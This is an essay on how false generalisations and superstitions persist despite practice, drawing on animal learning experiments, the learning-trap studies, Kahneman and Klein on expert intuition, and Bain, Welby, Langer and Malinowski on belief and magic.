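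In *The Paranoid Optimist*, Haselton and Nettle (2006) use this reasoning to explain many biases in human judgement. According to their *error management theory*, if one kind of error was consistently more harmful than the other over evolutionary history, selection produced a bias towards the less harmful one. They imagine a place with nine sticks for every snake, where missing a snake can be 50 times as harmful as avoiding a stick. An animal there should move away even when what it sees is five times as typical of a stick as of a snake. The theory also predicts overconfidence wherever missing an opportunity harmed our ancestors more than trying and failing. Because it can explain both fear and confidence, it is hard to test unless we can estimate the harm from each error without looking at the bias first.

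The fleeing animal does not necessarily have a false belief. It is usually mistaken if it believes at each rustle that a predator is there, but it can be right every time if it believes only that there is a small chance of one, like a driver who fastens a seat belt without expecting a crash. Haselton and Nettle do not distinguish these cases, because they define adopting a belief as behaving or reasoning as if it were true.

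Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020) separate distorted beliefs from mistaken choices in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*. In one of their examples, Charles offers Ryan a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of winning $10,000 and a 99 per cent chance of losing a dollar. Ryan knows the odds and accepts. Although he nearly always loses, he has no false belief, and accepting is a good decision.

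Changing the consequences of errors can help distinguish a false belief from a cautious policy. If false alarms become more harmful, someone who is merely cautious should become less so, while someone who expects a predator should go on expecting it. In an experiment by Efferson and colleagues, people's choices changed when one error had worse consequences than the other. The researchers also tried to activate a supposed bias towards detecting hidden agents, but the attempt had no detectable effect. These results favour a cautious policy as the explanation in that experiment, though one failed attempt to trigger a bias is weak evidence against such biases in general.

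Hearing provides better evidence of a real distortion. Haselton and Nettle describe John Neuhoff's experiments with loudspeakers that moved on cables. Listeners judged sounds getting louder to be closer than equally distant sounds getting quieter. Being ready too early for an approaching object is usually safer than being ready too late, but the listeners still misjudged where the sound was. Selection seems to have produced both cautious policies and distorted judgements.

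*Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, which describes a 2024 model, finds that the best degree of bias depends on the difference in harm between the two errors, after allowing for how often each situation occurs. How much an animal should invest in telling the situations apart depends on the sum of the two harms. When both errors are very harmful, selection favours better eyes and ears, with little bias.

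### Superstition in animals

In *The evolution of superstitious and superstition-like behaviour* (2009), Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko modelled animals that respond to signs unconnected to what they fear. An animal cannot work out a separate probability for every sign, so it has to treat some alike.

We can illustrate this with the costs of 1 and 99. Suppose a predator causes 5 per cent of rustles in the grass and none in the treetops, but the animal does not distinguish the two. If it hears both equally often, a predator causes 2.5 per cent of all the rustles it hears. This is above the 1 per cent threshold, so the animal does best to flee from every rustle, including those in the treetops. If treetop rustles were ten times as common as grass rustles, a predator would cause about 0.45 per cent of the total, and the animal would do better to ignore them all.

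Foster and Kokko concluded that behaviour that looks superstitious is an inevitable part of adaptive behaviour in every organism. But their definition of superstition is broad and requires no belief about spirits or luck. The model is better at explaining why a deer bolts when the treetops rustle than why a person fears Friday the thirteenth, so it does not settle Lady Welby's puzzle about human superstition.

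### Hoffman's simulations

The psychologist Donald Hoffman goes further and argues that selection drives accurate perception to extinction. In computer simulations that he and his colleagues published from 2010 onwards, creatures competed for territories with different amounts of resources. Some perceived roughly how much of a resource there was, while others perceived only how good that amount was for them. More was not always better, just as too little water or too much can kill a creature. The creatures that perceived only the benefit usually drove the others to extinction. Hoffman calls this result "fitness beats truth". He compares perception to the icons on a computer screen, which are useful although they look nothing like the circuits inside.

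Suppose pools contain from 0 to 10 units of water, with 5 being ideal, and a creature can perceive only two categories. If these are "little" and "much", it cannot tell an ideal pool from a flood or from an almost empty one. With "good" and "bad", it can choose well every time.

One objection is that a creature that perceives a pool as good to drink from is perceiving a fact about the pool, though a different fact from the one perceived by a creature that sees the amount of water. The comparison is also unfair in a later mathematical version of the argument, where a creature using the "truth" strategy settles on the single most probable state of the world before it acts and ignores the other possibilities. A creature that kept track of their probabilities, and knew how each amount of water would affect it, would choose as well as its rival.

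The most important objection to Hoffman's result is that real creatures want more than one thing. A creature that can only tell good drinking pools from bad ones does not know which of the bad ones is shallow enough to wade across. In *Flexible goals require that inflexible perceptual systems produce veridical representations*, Marlene Berke and colleagues (2022) simulated creatures with changing goals and found that accurate perception did better as it had to serve more goals. Whyte relied on a similar idea when he required a belief's truth to guarantee success whatever the desire. Hoffman's result may therefore hold for a simple creature that uses perception for one purpose, but it is much less convincing for people.

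### Customs that nobody understands

Customs can also improve without anyone learning why they work, if people tend to copy those who do well. In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2015) gives the example of manioc, or cassava, a starchy root whose bitter varieties release cyanide. The Tukanoan people of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the solids for two more days before baking them.

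Henrich points out that boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but leaves enough cyanide to cause harm over many years. A cook who skipped the long steps would save much work and notice nothing wrong. If she later became ill, she would have little reason to blame a change she made years earlier. He concludes that individual experience could not have produced the method. People copied their elders faithfully, and safer methods spread because the families that used them did better.

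If he is right, selection corrects what people do with manioc and leaves their explanations alone. The practical generalisation is that roots prepared in this way are safe to eat, and a false theory about why can survive alongside it indefinitely. *Evolution and truth*, a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, similarly argues that what matters for Amazonian peoples who obtain poisons from frogs is knowing that the poisons work, even if they explain them by magic.

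Henrich arguably underestimates how much people understand. Anyone who has been ill after eating badly prepared manioc knows that the root is poisonous, and cooks can taste whether a step has made it less bitter. Some steps also have obvious uses, such as washing the grated root to extract the starch. Henrich's cook who skips steps is hypothetical, and nobody recorded how the method developed. It may have come from copying, reasoning and deliberate trials, in proportions we can no longer determine.

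Evidence from Africa partly supports Henrich. Many African communities have effective ways of soaking and fermenting manioc. *Shortcuts in cassava processing and risk of dietary cyanide exposure in Zaire* (Banea, Poulter and Rosling, 1992) describes an area where a new road had made it easier to sell the roots in the city. Villagers shortened the soaking from about three days to one, and some people developed konzo, a paralysis of the legs linked to cyanide from manioc. The time saved was obvious at once, while the harm was delayed and did not affect everyone. But the villagers had given up a safe method they inherited, so tradition does not always protect a practice whose purpose is hard to see.

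Copying can also preserve harmful customs. In the model by Efferson and colleagues, people see what others have chosen before choosing, and a few early accidents can lead almost everyone to make the same mistake. This happened only when the two possible errors were equally harmful and people had no bias toward either choice. A real custom can also put people who abandon it at a disadvantage. Foot binding lasted for centuries in China although it crippled women. One explanation is that a family that gave it up alone would have found it hard to marry off its daughters, so binding worked for parents who wanted their daughters to marry.

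## When practice fails to correct a generalisation

The villagers in Zaire who cut short the soaking of their manioc acted on a false generalisation every time they ate it, but this did not protect them from konzo. Failure corrects a generalisation only if five conditions are met. Someone must act on the generalisation, the action must fail because the generalisation is false, and that person must notice the failure, blame the right belief and still be able to change. Experiments with pigeons, dogs and people show what happens when one of these conditions is missing.

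### Actions that succeed anyway

A creature that gets what it wants whatever it does will never learn from failure that its methods are useless. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner put eight hungry pigeons in this situation in an experiment he reported in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948). Each bird spent a few minutes a day in a cage where a clock swung a food hopper into reach at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, regardless of what the bird did. Six still developed habits so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when they counted them. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between meals. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

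Skinner thought that a bird tends to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when food arrived, which makes it more likely to be doing the same thing when food next comes. He compared the birds to card players with rituals for changing their luck, and to a bowler who twists an arm after releasing the ball. On this account, the first bird had something like the practical generalisation that turning brings food. The generalisation was false, but food kept arriving as the bird turned.

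After Skinner stopped the food, the habit faded slowly. One pigeon, which he had been feeding once a minute, hopped from side to side more than 10,000 times before it had almost quit. Like the pigeon that got food for only half its pecks, this pigeon was used to going unrewarded. When Skinner resumed the timed feeding, the hopping came back.

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, watched the birds more closely and came to doubt Skinner's explanation. They fed four pigeons regardless of what the birds did, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging about 8 seconds, over 72 to 137 daily sessions. An observer recorded each kind of movement and when it occurred. The birds settled into circling, flapping their wings or moving about soon after a meal, and nearly all of them pecked at the wall near the hopper as the next meal approached. The circling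 and flapping rarely coincided with food, so accidental reward could not easily explain them.

Skinner's account could not easily explain the pecking either. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent more time with their heads in the hopper opening than on anything else, and this was what they were most often doing when food came. If Skinner was right, the food should have strengthened that habit. Instead, the habit disappeared abruptly and pecking replaced it. One bird did not peck in any of its first seven sessions, then switched to pecking by the eighth. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, calls the result a direct contradiction of Skinner's account. Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that pigeons naturally peck at food and come to peck when they expect it, though they admitted that this did not cover every case.

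Later experiments complicated both accounts. Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The basis of superstitious behavior*, found that pigeons stayed mostly at the hopper wall but did not peck it. They stepped from side to side, bobbed their heads and swung their necks like pendulums, much as two of Skinner's birds had. Timberlake and Lucas thought these movements came from the way pigeons naturally search for food. Skinner never gave up his observation, and the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection* quotes him as saying that he had repeated it many times, often as a lecture demonstration. But his critics mainly object to his explanation of the birds' habits.

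If the critics are right, a pigeon that sways before a meal may simply be expecting food at about that time, and correctly, rather than treating the swaying as a way to get it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that accidental rewards create false generalisations, but it still illustrates well why practice would not correct one. Someone who drinks a herbal tea for every cold, and recovers each time within ten days, is in the position Skinner thought his pigeons were in. The tea never fails because the colds would have gone anyway, and the drinker could discover this only by sometimes going without it.

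### Beliefs that keep people away from the evidence

In 1953 the American psychologists Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne reported an experiment on dogs whose actions kept them from discovering that a danger had gone. Each dog was in a box divided in two by a barrier. The experimenters gave a signal, and ten seconds later they gave the dog a severe shock through the floor unless it had already jumped to the other side. Once the dogs had learned to jump in time, the experimenters switched the shock off. The dogs kept jumping at the signal for 200 more trials, and tended to jump sooner as the trials went on.

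Jumping still led to safety, as it had when the shock was real. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a dog that expects no shock after jumping, and gets none, has no prediction error to learn from. Ramsey's chicken likewise has none when it avoids caterpillars it believes are poisonous and comes to no harm.

The experimenters then tried to stop the jumping. For some dogs, they blocked the way with glass on some trials, so that the dog had to stay and find that no shock came. They shocked others for jumping. Neither method alone worked on most of the dogs, but combining them usually did. Some of the dogs that were shocked for jumping jumped even faster. Jumping now brought them immediate pain, and they still could not stop. These shocks were unusually severe, and animals in many other experiments have given up avoidance sooner.

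Avoidance can protect a false belief even after a mild disappointment. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat which has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one either. For example, if a restaurant serves a good meal on 70% of visits, and each of 100 diners goes back until they have one bad meal, about 30 will stop after their first visit and never find out that most of its meals are good.

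| Visit | Diners who go | Diners who quit afterwards | Share of good meals among those who quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 0% |
| 2 | 70 | 21 | 50% |
| 3 | 49 | 15 | 67% |
| 4 | 34 | 10 | 75% |
| 5 | 24 | 7 | 80% |

After five chances to visit, only 17 of the 100 diners are still going (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). If all 100 judge the restaurant by the meals they have had, they estimate on average that 51% of its meals are good, well below the true 70%. The 30 who quit after their first visit have the lowest opinion of it, and they won't discover their mistake because they don't go back. The 17 who have had only good meals think too well of it, but later visits will correct them.

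The errors that persist are therefore mostly underestimates. At a restaurant where only 30% of meals are good, 30 of the 100 diners would have a good first meal and be too optimistic. They would go back and soon discover their mistake, and fewer than one in 400 of all diners would still be going after five meals. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, makes the general point that learners who stay away after a bad experience correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. He extends it to people who just go less often to places they think are worse, since they too gather less of the evidence that would change their minds.

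Denrell and March argued that this could explain why people and organisations seem to dislike risk and novelty. A risky option is more likely to produce an early disappointment, and a new one may look worse at first than it is. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but experimenters have found it difficult to produce the effect in the laboratory with a single uncertain option, possibly because people are more patient than the diners in the table.

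### Learning traps

The effect becomes a problem of generalisation when someone decides what else is like the thing that disappointed them. A diner who has a bad meal at a restaurant by the harbour may avoid only that restaurant, or every restaurant by the harbour. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, studied this with a game in which 101 people played beekeepers. They saw cartoon bees one at a time and decided whether to harvest honey from each bee's hive. The bees differed in legs, body pattern, wings and antennae, but only two of these features determined which bees were dangerous. For one player, the dangerous bees might be the quarter with both a spotted body and six legs. Harvesting from a friendly bee's hive earned the player two cents, harvesting from a dangerous bee's hive lost them ten, and staying away earned nothing.

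Some players found out which kind of bee was in a hive whatever they chose, while others found out only if they harvested. After 64 turns, all of them took a test without feedback. The first group made the right choice 81.5% of the time, and the second group 71.5%. The second group also followed a rule based on a single feature more closely. The true share of dangerous hives was 25%. On average, the first group estimated it at 28% and the second at 36%, but this difference was only marginally significant. The groups did not differ significantly in average earnings.

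A player who loses money on a spotted bee with six legs may conclude that spotted bees are dangerous. Spotted bees with two legs are friendly, but a player who holds the false belief gets stuck with it, because they avoid every spotted bee and so never harvest from a friendly one. Rich and Gureckis also simulated the game with a computer model that learns which features to attend to. The simulated players got stuck when they received feedback only on the bees they approached. They did not get stuck when they received the same amount of feedback on bees chosen at random, so the problem was which bees they learned about.

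In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) call a stable false belief that survives extensive experience a *learning trap*, and report further experiments in which people fell into this one. Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021) report in *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* that, in Rich and Gureckis's version of the task, fewer than 25% of the people who got feedback only when they approached learned the full rule. Most relied on one feature. FORRT's online record of replications lists a successful repeat of the first experiment from 2023. The groups differed in their use of a one-feature rule by 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original.

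The size of the trap varies between experiments. In *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) ran a similar game with 456 people, in which a friendly bee earned one point and a dangerous one lost three. Among people who saw the bees in a random order and always got feedback, 72% used the full rule at the end and 5% used a one-feature rule. When feedback came only after approaching, the figures were 48% and 21%. One-feature rules were more common still, at 43%, among people given a misleading start. Before meeting a dangerous bee, these people met only one of the two kinds of friendly bee that shared a feature with the dangerous ones, so a single feature seemed to explain everything.

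The scoring helps explain why people are content with such a rule. Over 16 bees, someone who follows the full rule earns 12 points, someone who relies on one relevant feature earns 8, and someone who approaches every bee earns nothing. The one-feature rule is much better than having no rule, and it never leads to a sting. Its only fault is that players who follow it avoid four friendly bees in every 16, which they can't notice if they get no feedback on those bees.

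*Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments* reports two experiments, involving 316 people, in which the features that predicted gains and losses changed partway through. People in the trap, who had settled on an incomplete rule before the change, were unlikely to notice it or to learn the new rule.

### Failures that people miss or misread

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished *kind* learning environments, where people get accurate and plentiful feedback on their judgements, from *wicked* ones, where the feedback is missing or misleading. His best-known example of a wicked environment came from the physician and essayist Lewis Thomas. In the early twentieth century, a doctor at a New York hospital was famous for recognising typhoid before other doctors could see any sign of it. He diagnosed it by feeling patients' tongues, and he did not wash his hands between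 patients. Many of the patients he picked out developed typhoid because he had infected them.

This doctor had plenty of practice and prompt results. His false generalisation was that a certain feel of the tongue meant typhoid was on its way, and acting on it made his predictions come true. He seemed to succeed at diagnosis while failing badly at keeping his patients well, which he also wanted. He could see that they were ill, but he blamed the disease they already seemed to have, so seeing more patients would only have made him more confident.

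Hogarth's colleague Hillel Einhorn imagined a milder version, in which a waiter in a busy restaurant believes that well-dressed customers tip better. He therefore gives them better service, and they do tip better. To find out whether their clothes made any difference, he would have to serve some badly dressed customers just as well and risk losing money on them.

In other cases nobody sees the failures. Suppose that 70 of 100 applicants for a job would do it well, and an employer picks ten of them by the firmness of their handshakes, which has nothing to do with the work. About seven of the ten will do well, and the employer may conclude that the handshake is a good test. But about 63 of the 90 rejected applicants would have done well too, and the employer never sees them work. Rich and Gureckis make the related point that an employer who attends to only a few features of applicants can go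 on screening out good candidates, just as their players went on avoiding friendly bees.

In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein published a joint article on when to trust an experienced person's intuition. They had started from opposite sides. Klein had studied fire commanders, who often knew what to do in a burning building without comparing options. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and had felt confident in his assessments even after learning that they predicted almost nothing. The two agreed that an intuition deserves trust only if there are regular cues to what will happen and the person has had a good chance to learn them, through long practice with prompt and clear feedback.

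In Kahneman and Klein's view, fire commanders meet both conditions, and so do nurses who care for premature babies and can sometimes spot an infection before a blood test does. Skill can develop even when the cues are uncertain, as in poker, where a player with the best hand can still lose but the odds are regular. Stock pickers fail the first condition because share prices already reflect most of what is publicly known, and Kahneman and Klein thought that long-range political forecasters failed it too. Drawing on an earlier review by James Shanteau, they also listed professions whose experts perform well, including livestock judges, astronomers and test pilots, and professions whose experts perform poorly, including clinical psychologists, court judges and college admissions officers.

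Within one profession, one of the two conditions can hold without the other. In a later book, Kahneman contrasted anaesthetists, who quickly see the effects of what they do, with radiologists, who hear little about the abnormalities they miss. The cues in an X-ray may be regular, but a radiologist who overlooks a tumour and never hears about it cannot learn from the mistake.

The bee experiments suggest that the second condition, a good chance to learn, must include finding out about the cases one has decided against. The cues in the game were completely reliable, and feedback after each harvest was immediate and clear. But people got no feedback on the bees they avoided, and many settled on the wrong rule. Fire commanders often do find out when they are wrong to dismiss a danger, because a fire they underestimate will spread, whereas admissions officers rarely learn how a rejected student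 would have done.

### Remedies

The remedy that works best in the laboratory is giving people feedback on everything, including the options they did not try. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, 72% of the people who had a misleading start learned the full rule with this feedback, the same share as among those who saw the bees in a random order. Outside the laboratory, someone would have to know what the untried option would have produced. Nobody can tell a diner how the meals they did not eat would have tasted, although a hospital can tell a radiologist which patients later turned out to have cancer.

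The diner could instead be more patient. If each of the 100 diners waited for a second bad meal before giving up, about 53 would still be going to the better restaurant after five chances, instead of 17. But diners at the worse restaurant would also have to eat two bad meals before leaving it. Denrell and March found the same trade-off more generally, with learners who adapt more slowly or less precisely, or who remember less reliably, being less likely to reject good options too soon but more likely to stay with bad ones. As error management theory explains, how much patience is worthwhile depends on how much harm another failure would do, which is little for a bad dinner but possibly a lot for a snake bite.

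Changing what people experience first has mostly not helped. Liu and colleagues let one group meet every kind of friendly bee before the first dangerous one, so that no single feature would seem to explain everything. At the end, 54% of this group used the full rule and 29% used a one-feature rule, compared with 48% and 21% of people who saw the bees in a random order. This was not a reliable improvement. In a repeat of the experiment with different pictures, meeting the friendly bees first reduced the use of one-feature rules but did not lead more people to the full rule. Participants could still avoid any bee, so meeting a friendly one did not guarantee that they would find out it was friendly.

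Rich and Gureckis hoped to widen people's attention by making each bee more distinctive or by hiding some of its features. Both measures helped simulated players in long games. But *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning* (Hayes, Young and colleagues, 2025) reports that with real players, measures like these either failed to reduce the trap or made learning worse in general.

Li and colleagues had more success when they reversed the payoffs. They divided 215 people between the usual game and a version in which most bees cost a point and only those with one combination of features earned points, three each. Among people who got feedback only after approaching, the odds of using the full rule in the final test were about eight times as high in the reversed version as in the usual one. Li and colleagues attribute this to people paying more attention when losses are frequent. A simpler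 explanation is that people who follow a one-feature rule in the usual game avoid some friendly bees and never learn of the mistake. In the reversed game, they approach bees that cost them a point, so the mistake leads to repeated small failures. If this explanation is right, the experiment supports the idea that practice is better at correcting people who are too willing to try things than people who are too cautious.

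Children may do better than adults because they try more things. Liquin and Gopnik, in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task* (2022), gave preschoolers, schoolchildren and adults a task with a similar trap. The children explored more than the adults and learned more about how the task worked. But exploring can lead to losses, so it is reasonable in the short run for adults to avoid the losses they know about.

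Watching somebody else can also lead people to return to what they have been avoiding. Hayes and colleagues had 174 people play the bee game alone, and about a third fell into the trap. Those players then watched the choices of a computer display presented as another player, without seeing what the choices earned, and played again. Nearly 40% of those who saw it follow the full rule went on to find that rule themselves, while 93% of those who saw it follow their own one-feature rule stayed with theirs. In earlier work, fewer than 5% of people who fell into the trap early on had escaped through further practice alone.

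A second experiment, with 150 people, suggests that the players were not simply copying. People in the trap watched someone follow a different one-feature rule, which was no better than their own, yet about 30% of them went on to discover the full rule. The demonstration led them to try bees they had been avoiding, and the points they earned corrected the generalisation. In both experiments, most people who already knew the full rule kept it after watching someone follow a worse one. They had already harvested from the bees the other player was avoiding, and knew those bees were friendly.

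Most people in the trap still did not escape. Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2025), in *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps*, likewise found that watching a partner use the best rule helped a significant number of people, but most remained stuck. They concluded that the main difficulty was working out the partner's rule from the partner's choices. In the first experiment by Hayes and colleagues, 30% of the people who watched someone follow a different rule from their own did not realise it was different.

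## General beliefs that no action puts to the test

Players in the bee game who avoided friendly bees could have discovered their mistake by harvesting from one. But nobody can go to Sirius to check its distance, and nobody's plans depend on it, yet people who have read the figure seem to believe it. Bain saw that such beliefs were awkward for a theory that ties belief to action and tried to deal with them at the end of his chapter on belief.

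### Bain on Sirius

Bain began with occasions to act that may never come. Someone who says "if ever I go to America I will visit Niagara" is really prepared to visit it, even if they never go to America. In the same way, someone who believes that the earth is 25,000 miles round is prepared to rely on that figure if they ever have to sail round it.

A belief about the distance to Sirius is harder to test, because nobody will make the journey. Bain answered that astronomers measure the distance by the same kinds of observation and calculation that people rely on every day. They compare the star's direction from opposite sides of the earth's orbit, much as a surveyor works out the width of a river by sighting a tree from two points on the bank. Bain treated ancient history similarly. A traveller who expects to find Napoleon's battlefields is relying on written testimony, and can trust the same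 kind of testimony about the wars of the Roman republic.

Bain thought that much of what people say they believe would fail this test. Most people accept what they hear about science and history but would not stake anything serious on it. Some inherit a religion and never act, hope or fear because of it. He called such cases "beliefs falsely so called".

This does not quite save the view that all belief is readiness to act. Suppose two people read that Sirius is 8.6 light years away, but one misreads the figure as 86. Both trust surveyors equally and would act the same way on earth, so their trust in surveying cannot be what makes their beliefs about Sirius differ. Bain could reply that they would pack differently for a voyage there. That may save his definition, since a person can be ready to act without ever having occasion to. But the voyage will never take place, so its failure cannot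 correct the mistaken belief.

Bain concedes more in his last example. He remembered running up against a wall the day before to avoid a carriage, and this memory gave him no inclination to act. He still counted it as a belief because he felt the same way about it as about memories he did act on, though he added that he would avoid the spot if he were likely to be trapped there again. A feeling that distinguishes beliefs is close to what Hume had proposed, and Bain had meant to explain belief without one.

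Bain was right that practice can test a method that people also use on distant things. If surveyors' geometry were wrong, bridges would not meet in the middle. But practice on earth will not expose a mistake that affects only the stars. In 1952 the astronomer Walter Baade announced that his colleagues had been confusing two types of pulsating star, and the accepted distance to the Andromeda galaxy roughly doubled. No practical failure had exposed the error, because nobody travels there.

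### Lady Welby's paradox

Bain could dismiss a creed for making no difference to anyone's life, but not beliefs about spirits for which people made great sacrifices. Lady Welby, a self-taught English writer on language and meaning, wrote *An apparent Paradox in Mental Evolution* (1891) for a meeting of anthropologists in London. In it she asked how such beliefs about spirits could have lasted if evolution was true.

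She starts from the idea that living things survive by responding appropriately to what is around them, and that animals deceived by illusions die out in the long run. Human beings descend from the survivors, so they should have inherited a strong tendency to respond to what is really there. Yet people in many parts of the world have devoted food, labour and even human lives to the dead, which no other animal does. She cites a report that among some peoples of the Gold Coast a funeral was usually "absolute ruin to a poor family". Passing fancies would not have surprised her, but she wanted to know why whole communities had agreed on these beliefs and kept them for ages.

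Welby also thought that the evidence against them was easy to find. A man might set aside meat for a dead ancestor, believing that the ghost takes the goodness out of it and leaves the rest. But if he eats the offering during a famine, it feeds him like any other meat. Mourners might kill a slave to serve a dead chief because they have seen the chief in dreams and conclude that he lives on somewhere. If so, they should then dream of the chief with the slave beside him, but dreams don't reliably follow that pattern.

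She saw two possible explanations. One was that the growth of imagination had broken the connection between mind and reality that kept animals alive. She found this hard to accept, because evolution works by small steps and every earlier step had strengthened the connection. The other was that the beliefs contained some truth about nature or human experience that early people had expressed badly, as in a poor translation. She preferred to explore this one, but did not say what that truth was.

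Like many Victorians, Welby treated colonised peoples of her own time as examples of "primitive man", and used reports about them to reconstruct the minds of the earliest humans. Later anthropologists rejected this because all living peoples have equally long histories, and none preserves an early stage of the human mind. The puzzle remains, though, since people in all kinds of societies, including hers, have held beliefs about spirits that worked to their disadvantage.

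In reply at the meeting, the statistician Francis Galton doubted that superstition was always a disadvantage. Fighters who expect supernatural help, or think the enemy's weapons cannot hurt them, may be more formidable because of it. The jurist Frederick Pollock pointed out that selection works only where there is effective competition. The Greek states all consulted omens, so the practice gave none of them an advantage over the others. He allowed that it could occasionally be disastrous. In 413 BC the Athenian general Nicias delayed his army's retreat from Syracuse because of an eclipse of the moon, and lost the army. Pollock also thought it would have been strange if people's early theories of the universe had been right.

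Welby replied to Galton that if a superstition preserves people, it may not be as baseless as it looks. This doesn't follow, because courage helps in battle whether or not the belief that inspires it is true. She answered Pollock's point about competition only by saying that nobody had yet investigated the matter as she proposed.

Pollock's answer seems to me the better one, but the paradox has a further problem, because Welby did not separate the cost of acting on a belief from the failure of the action. A lavish funeral ruins a poor family whether or not there are ghosts, just as a medicine can be expensive whether or not it works. If there are no ghosts, the attempt to make the dead comfortable fails, but the living cannot see that it has failed. So the belief in ghosts is a practical generalisation, but it lacks one of the five conditions for correction. The famine would be a better test,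 though a man who eats the offering and feels well can conclude that the ghost had not wanted it.

### Langer on symbols

The American philosopher Susanne Langer rejected the assumption that the human mind exists to guide practical action, which is what makes these beliefs look paradoxical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Susanne Langer* (2026) lists Welby among the many women whose work Langer commented on.

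Langer (1944), in *The Lord of Creation*, agreed with Welby about the facts. Sheep do not fear phantom sheep beyond the fence, while people fear ghosts and perform rites that sometimes kill them. She explained the difference by distinguishing signs from symbols. A sign announces something in the animal's surroundings, as the smell of smoke announces fire. An animal learns signs from experience, and they are "cashed in or voided by further experience". A symbol only brings a thing to mind. The word "fire" can make us think about a fire that went out a century ago or one that never burned, and we need not believe anything about our surroundings that could turn out to be wrong.

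This explains how general beliefs can go untested by action. A dog that hears "dinner" looks for food and soon finds out whether there is any, but a person can hear the same word and start a conversation about what the gods eat. Bain had given language much the same role.

Langer claimed that people need to turn experience into symbols, much as they need to eat. She thought they cannot bear what they cannot conceive, and that myths and rituals help them conceive of things like death. On her view, a rite is not a failed attempt to produce a practical result. She observed elsewhere that a man who drums to drive away his brother's malaria would never shoot an arrow blunt end first. He understands causes well enough, so he must be doing something else when he drums.

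Whether such a need exists is hard to test, because the main evidence for it is the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Langer also exaggerated the realism of animals. The dogs that kept jumping over a barrier long after the shocks had stopped were responding to a sign that nothing in their experience had contradicted. Like Welby, she still assumed that the minds of "savages" were more given to fantasy than those of civilised people.

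The main difficulty with the view that rites only express something is that people who perform them often say they want a result. A man who drums for his sick brother, for example, wants him to recover. If the view were right, we would also not expect people to use rites mainly where their other methods were unreliable. Fieldwork is needed to find out whether they do.

### Magic in the lagoon and on the open sea

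The anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski lived for several years among the people of eastern New Guinea and the nearby islands, and his best-known evidence comes from the Trobriand Islands. Villagers on the inner lagoon caught fish by poisoning the water, which was easy, safe and always worked. Villagers on the open coast faced danger, and their catch depended on whether shoals appeared. In *Magic, Science and Religion*, Malinowski (1925) reported that villagers used extensive magic for fishing on the open sea and none for fishing in the lagoon.

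He found the same division within a single activity. Trobriand gardeners knew a great deal about choosing soils and seedlings, and if a fence broke, they mended it. They would have smiled at anyone who suggested relying on magic and neglecting the work. They used magic against things that work could not control, such as drought, blight and bad luck. This is strong evidence against Welby's idea that early imagination had swept practical sense away, because the gardeners had many practical generalisations that failure had corrected, and they kept these separate from their magic.

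Malinowski also mentions that no Trobriand garden had ever been made without its rites, so the gardeners could not compare gardens with and without magic. The magic seemed to work in a good year, and in a bad year they could not tell how much worse the harvest would have been without it. A gardener who skipped the rites to find out would have risked the family's food.

Homans (1941), in *Anxiety and Ritual*, restated Malinowski's explanation that people feel anxious when they have done all they can and may still lose everything, and that the rites give them the confidence to get on with the work. If so, a rite can help the gardener even though it has no effect on the rain.

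Other researchers have looked for the same pattern among fishermen elsewhere. Mullen (1977), in Southern Exposure's *Texas Gulf Coast Fishing Lore*, compared men who fished in the sheltered bays of Texas with men who went out to sea for up to several weeks. The bay fishermen mostly told tall tales. The sea fishermen had many taboos, such as never saying "alligator" on board and never turning a hatch cover upside down. This fits Malinowski's account, but the sea fishermen also more often came from families that had fished for generations, and could have inherited their taboos along with the trade.

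In *Pigs, Priests and other Puzzles*, however, van Ginkel (1987) reviews studies from several coasts and finds no consensus on which risk matters. In one New England port, researchers attributed the taboos to physical danger. In East Anglia, trawler crews had the highest death rates but fewer taboos than drift-net crews, who were safer but had more money at stake. Danger to life therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Van Ginkel adds that anxiety does not explain the content of fishermen's taboos. Anxiety might make a crew want some rule to follow, but it would not lead crews in so many places to avoid pigs and clergymen.

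In baseball, the same players do both safe and uncertain things in a single game. George Gmelch, a former professional player who became an anthropologist, described in *Baseball Magic* (1971) how players had many rituals for pitching and batting, where even the best often fail, and hardly any for fielding, where they succeed about 97 per cent of the time. His evidence, like most on this subject, comes from observation rather than experiment. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society fairly concludes that critics have attacked Malinowski's particular examples, but that he was right to connect ritual with uncertain outcomes.

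Uncertainty makes people anxious, and it also makes false beliefs hard to detect. In the lagoon, people would soon notice that a rite was useless, because the fish die whether or not anyone performs it. At sea, the rite is sometimes followed by a good catch and sometimes by a bad one, and people can always find a reason for the bad ones. Van Ginkel retells the story of a man in the Newfoundland village of Cat Harbour who defied a taboo on working on Old Christmas Day, went into the woods and split his foot with an axe. He called it a coincidence, went out on the same day the next year, and split the other foot. His neighbours remembered this, but nobody keeps count of the people who broke a taboo and came home unhurt.

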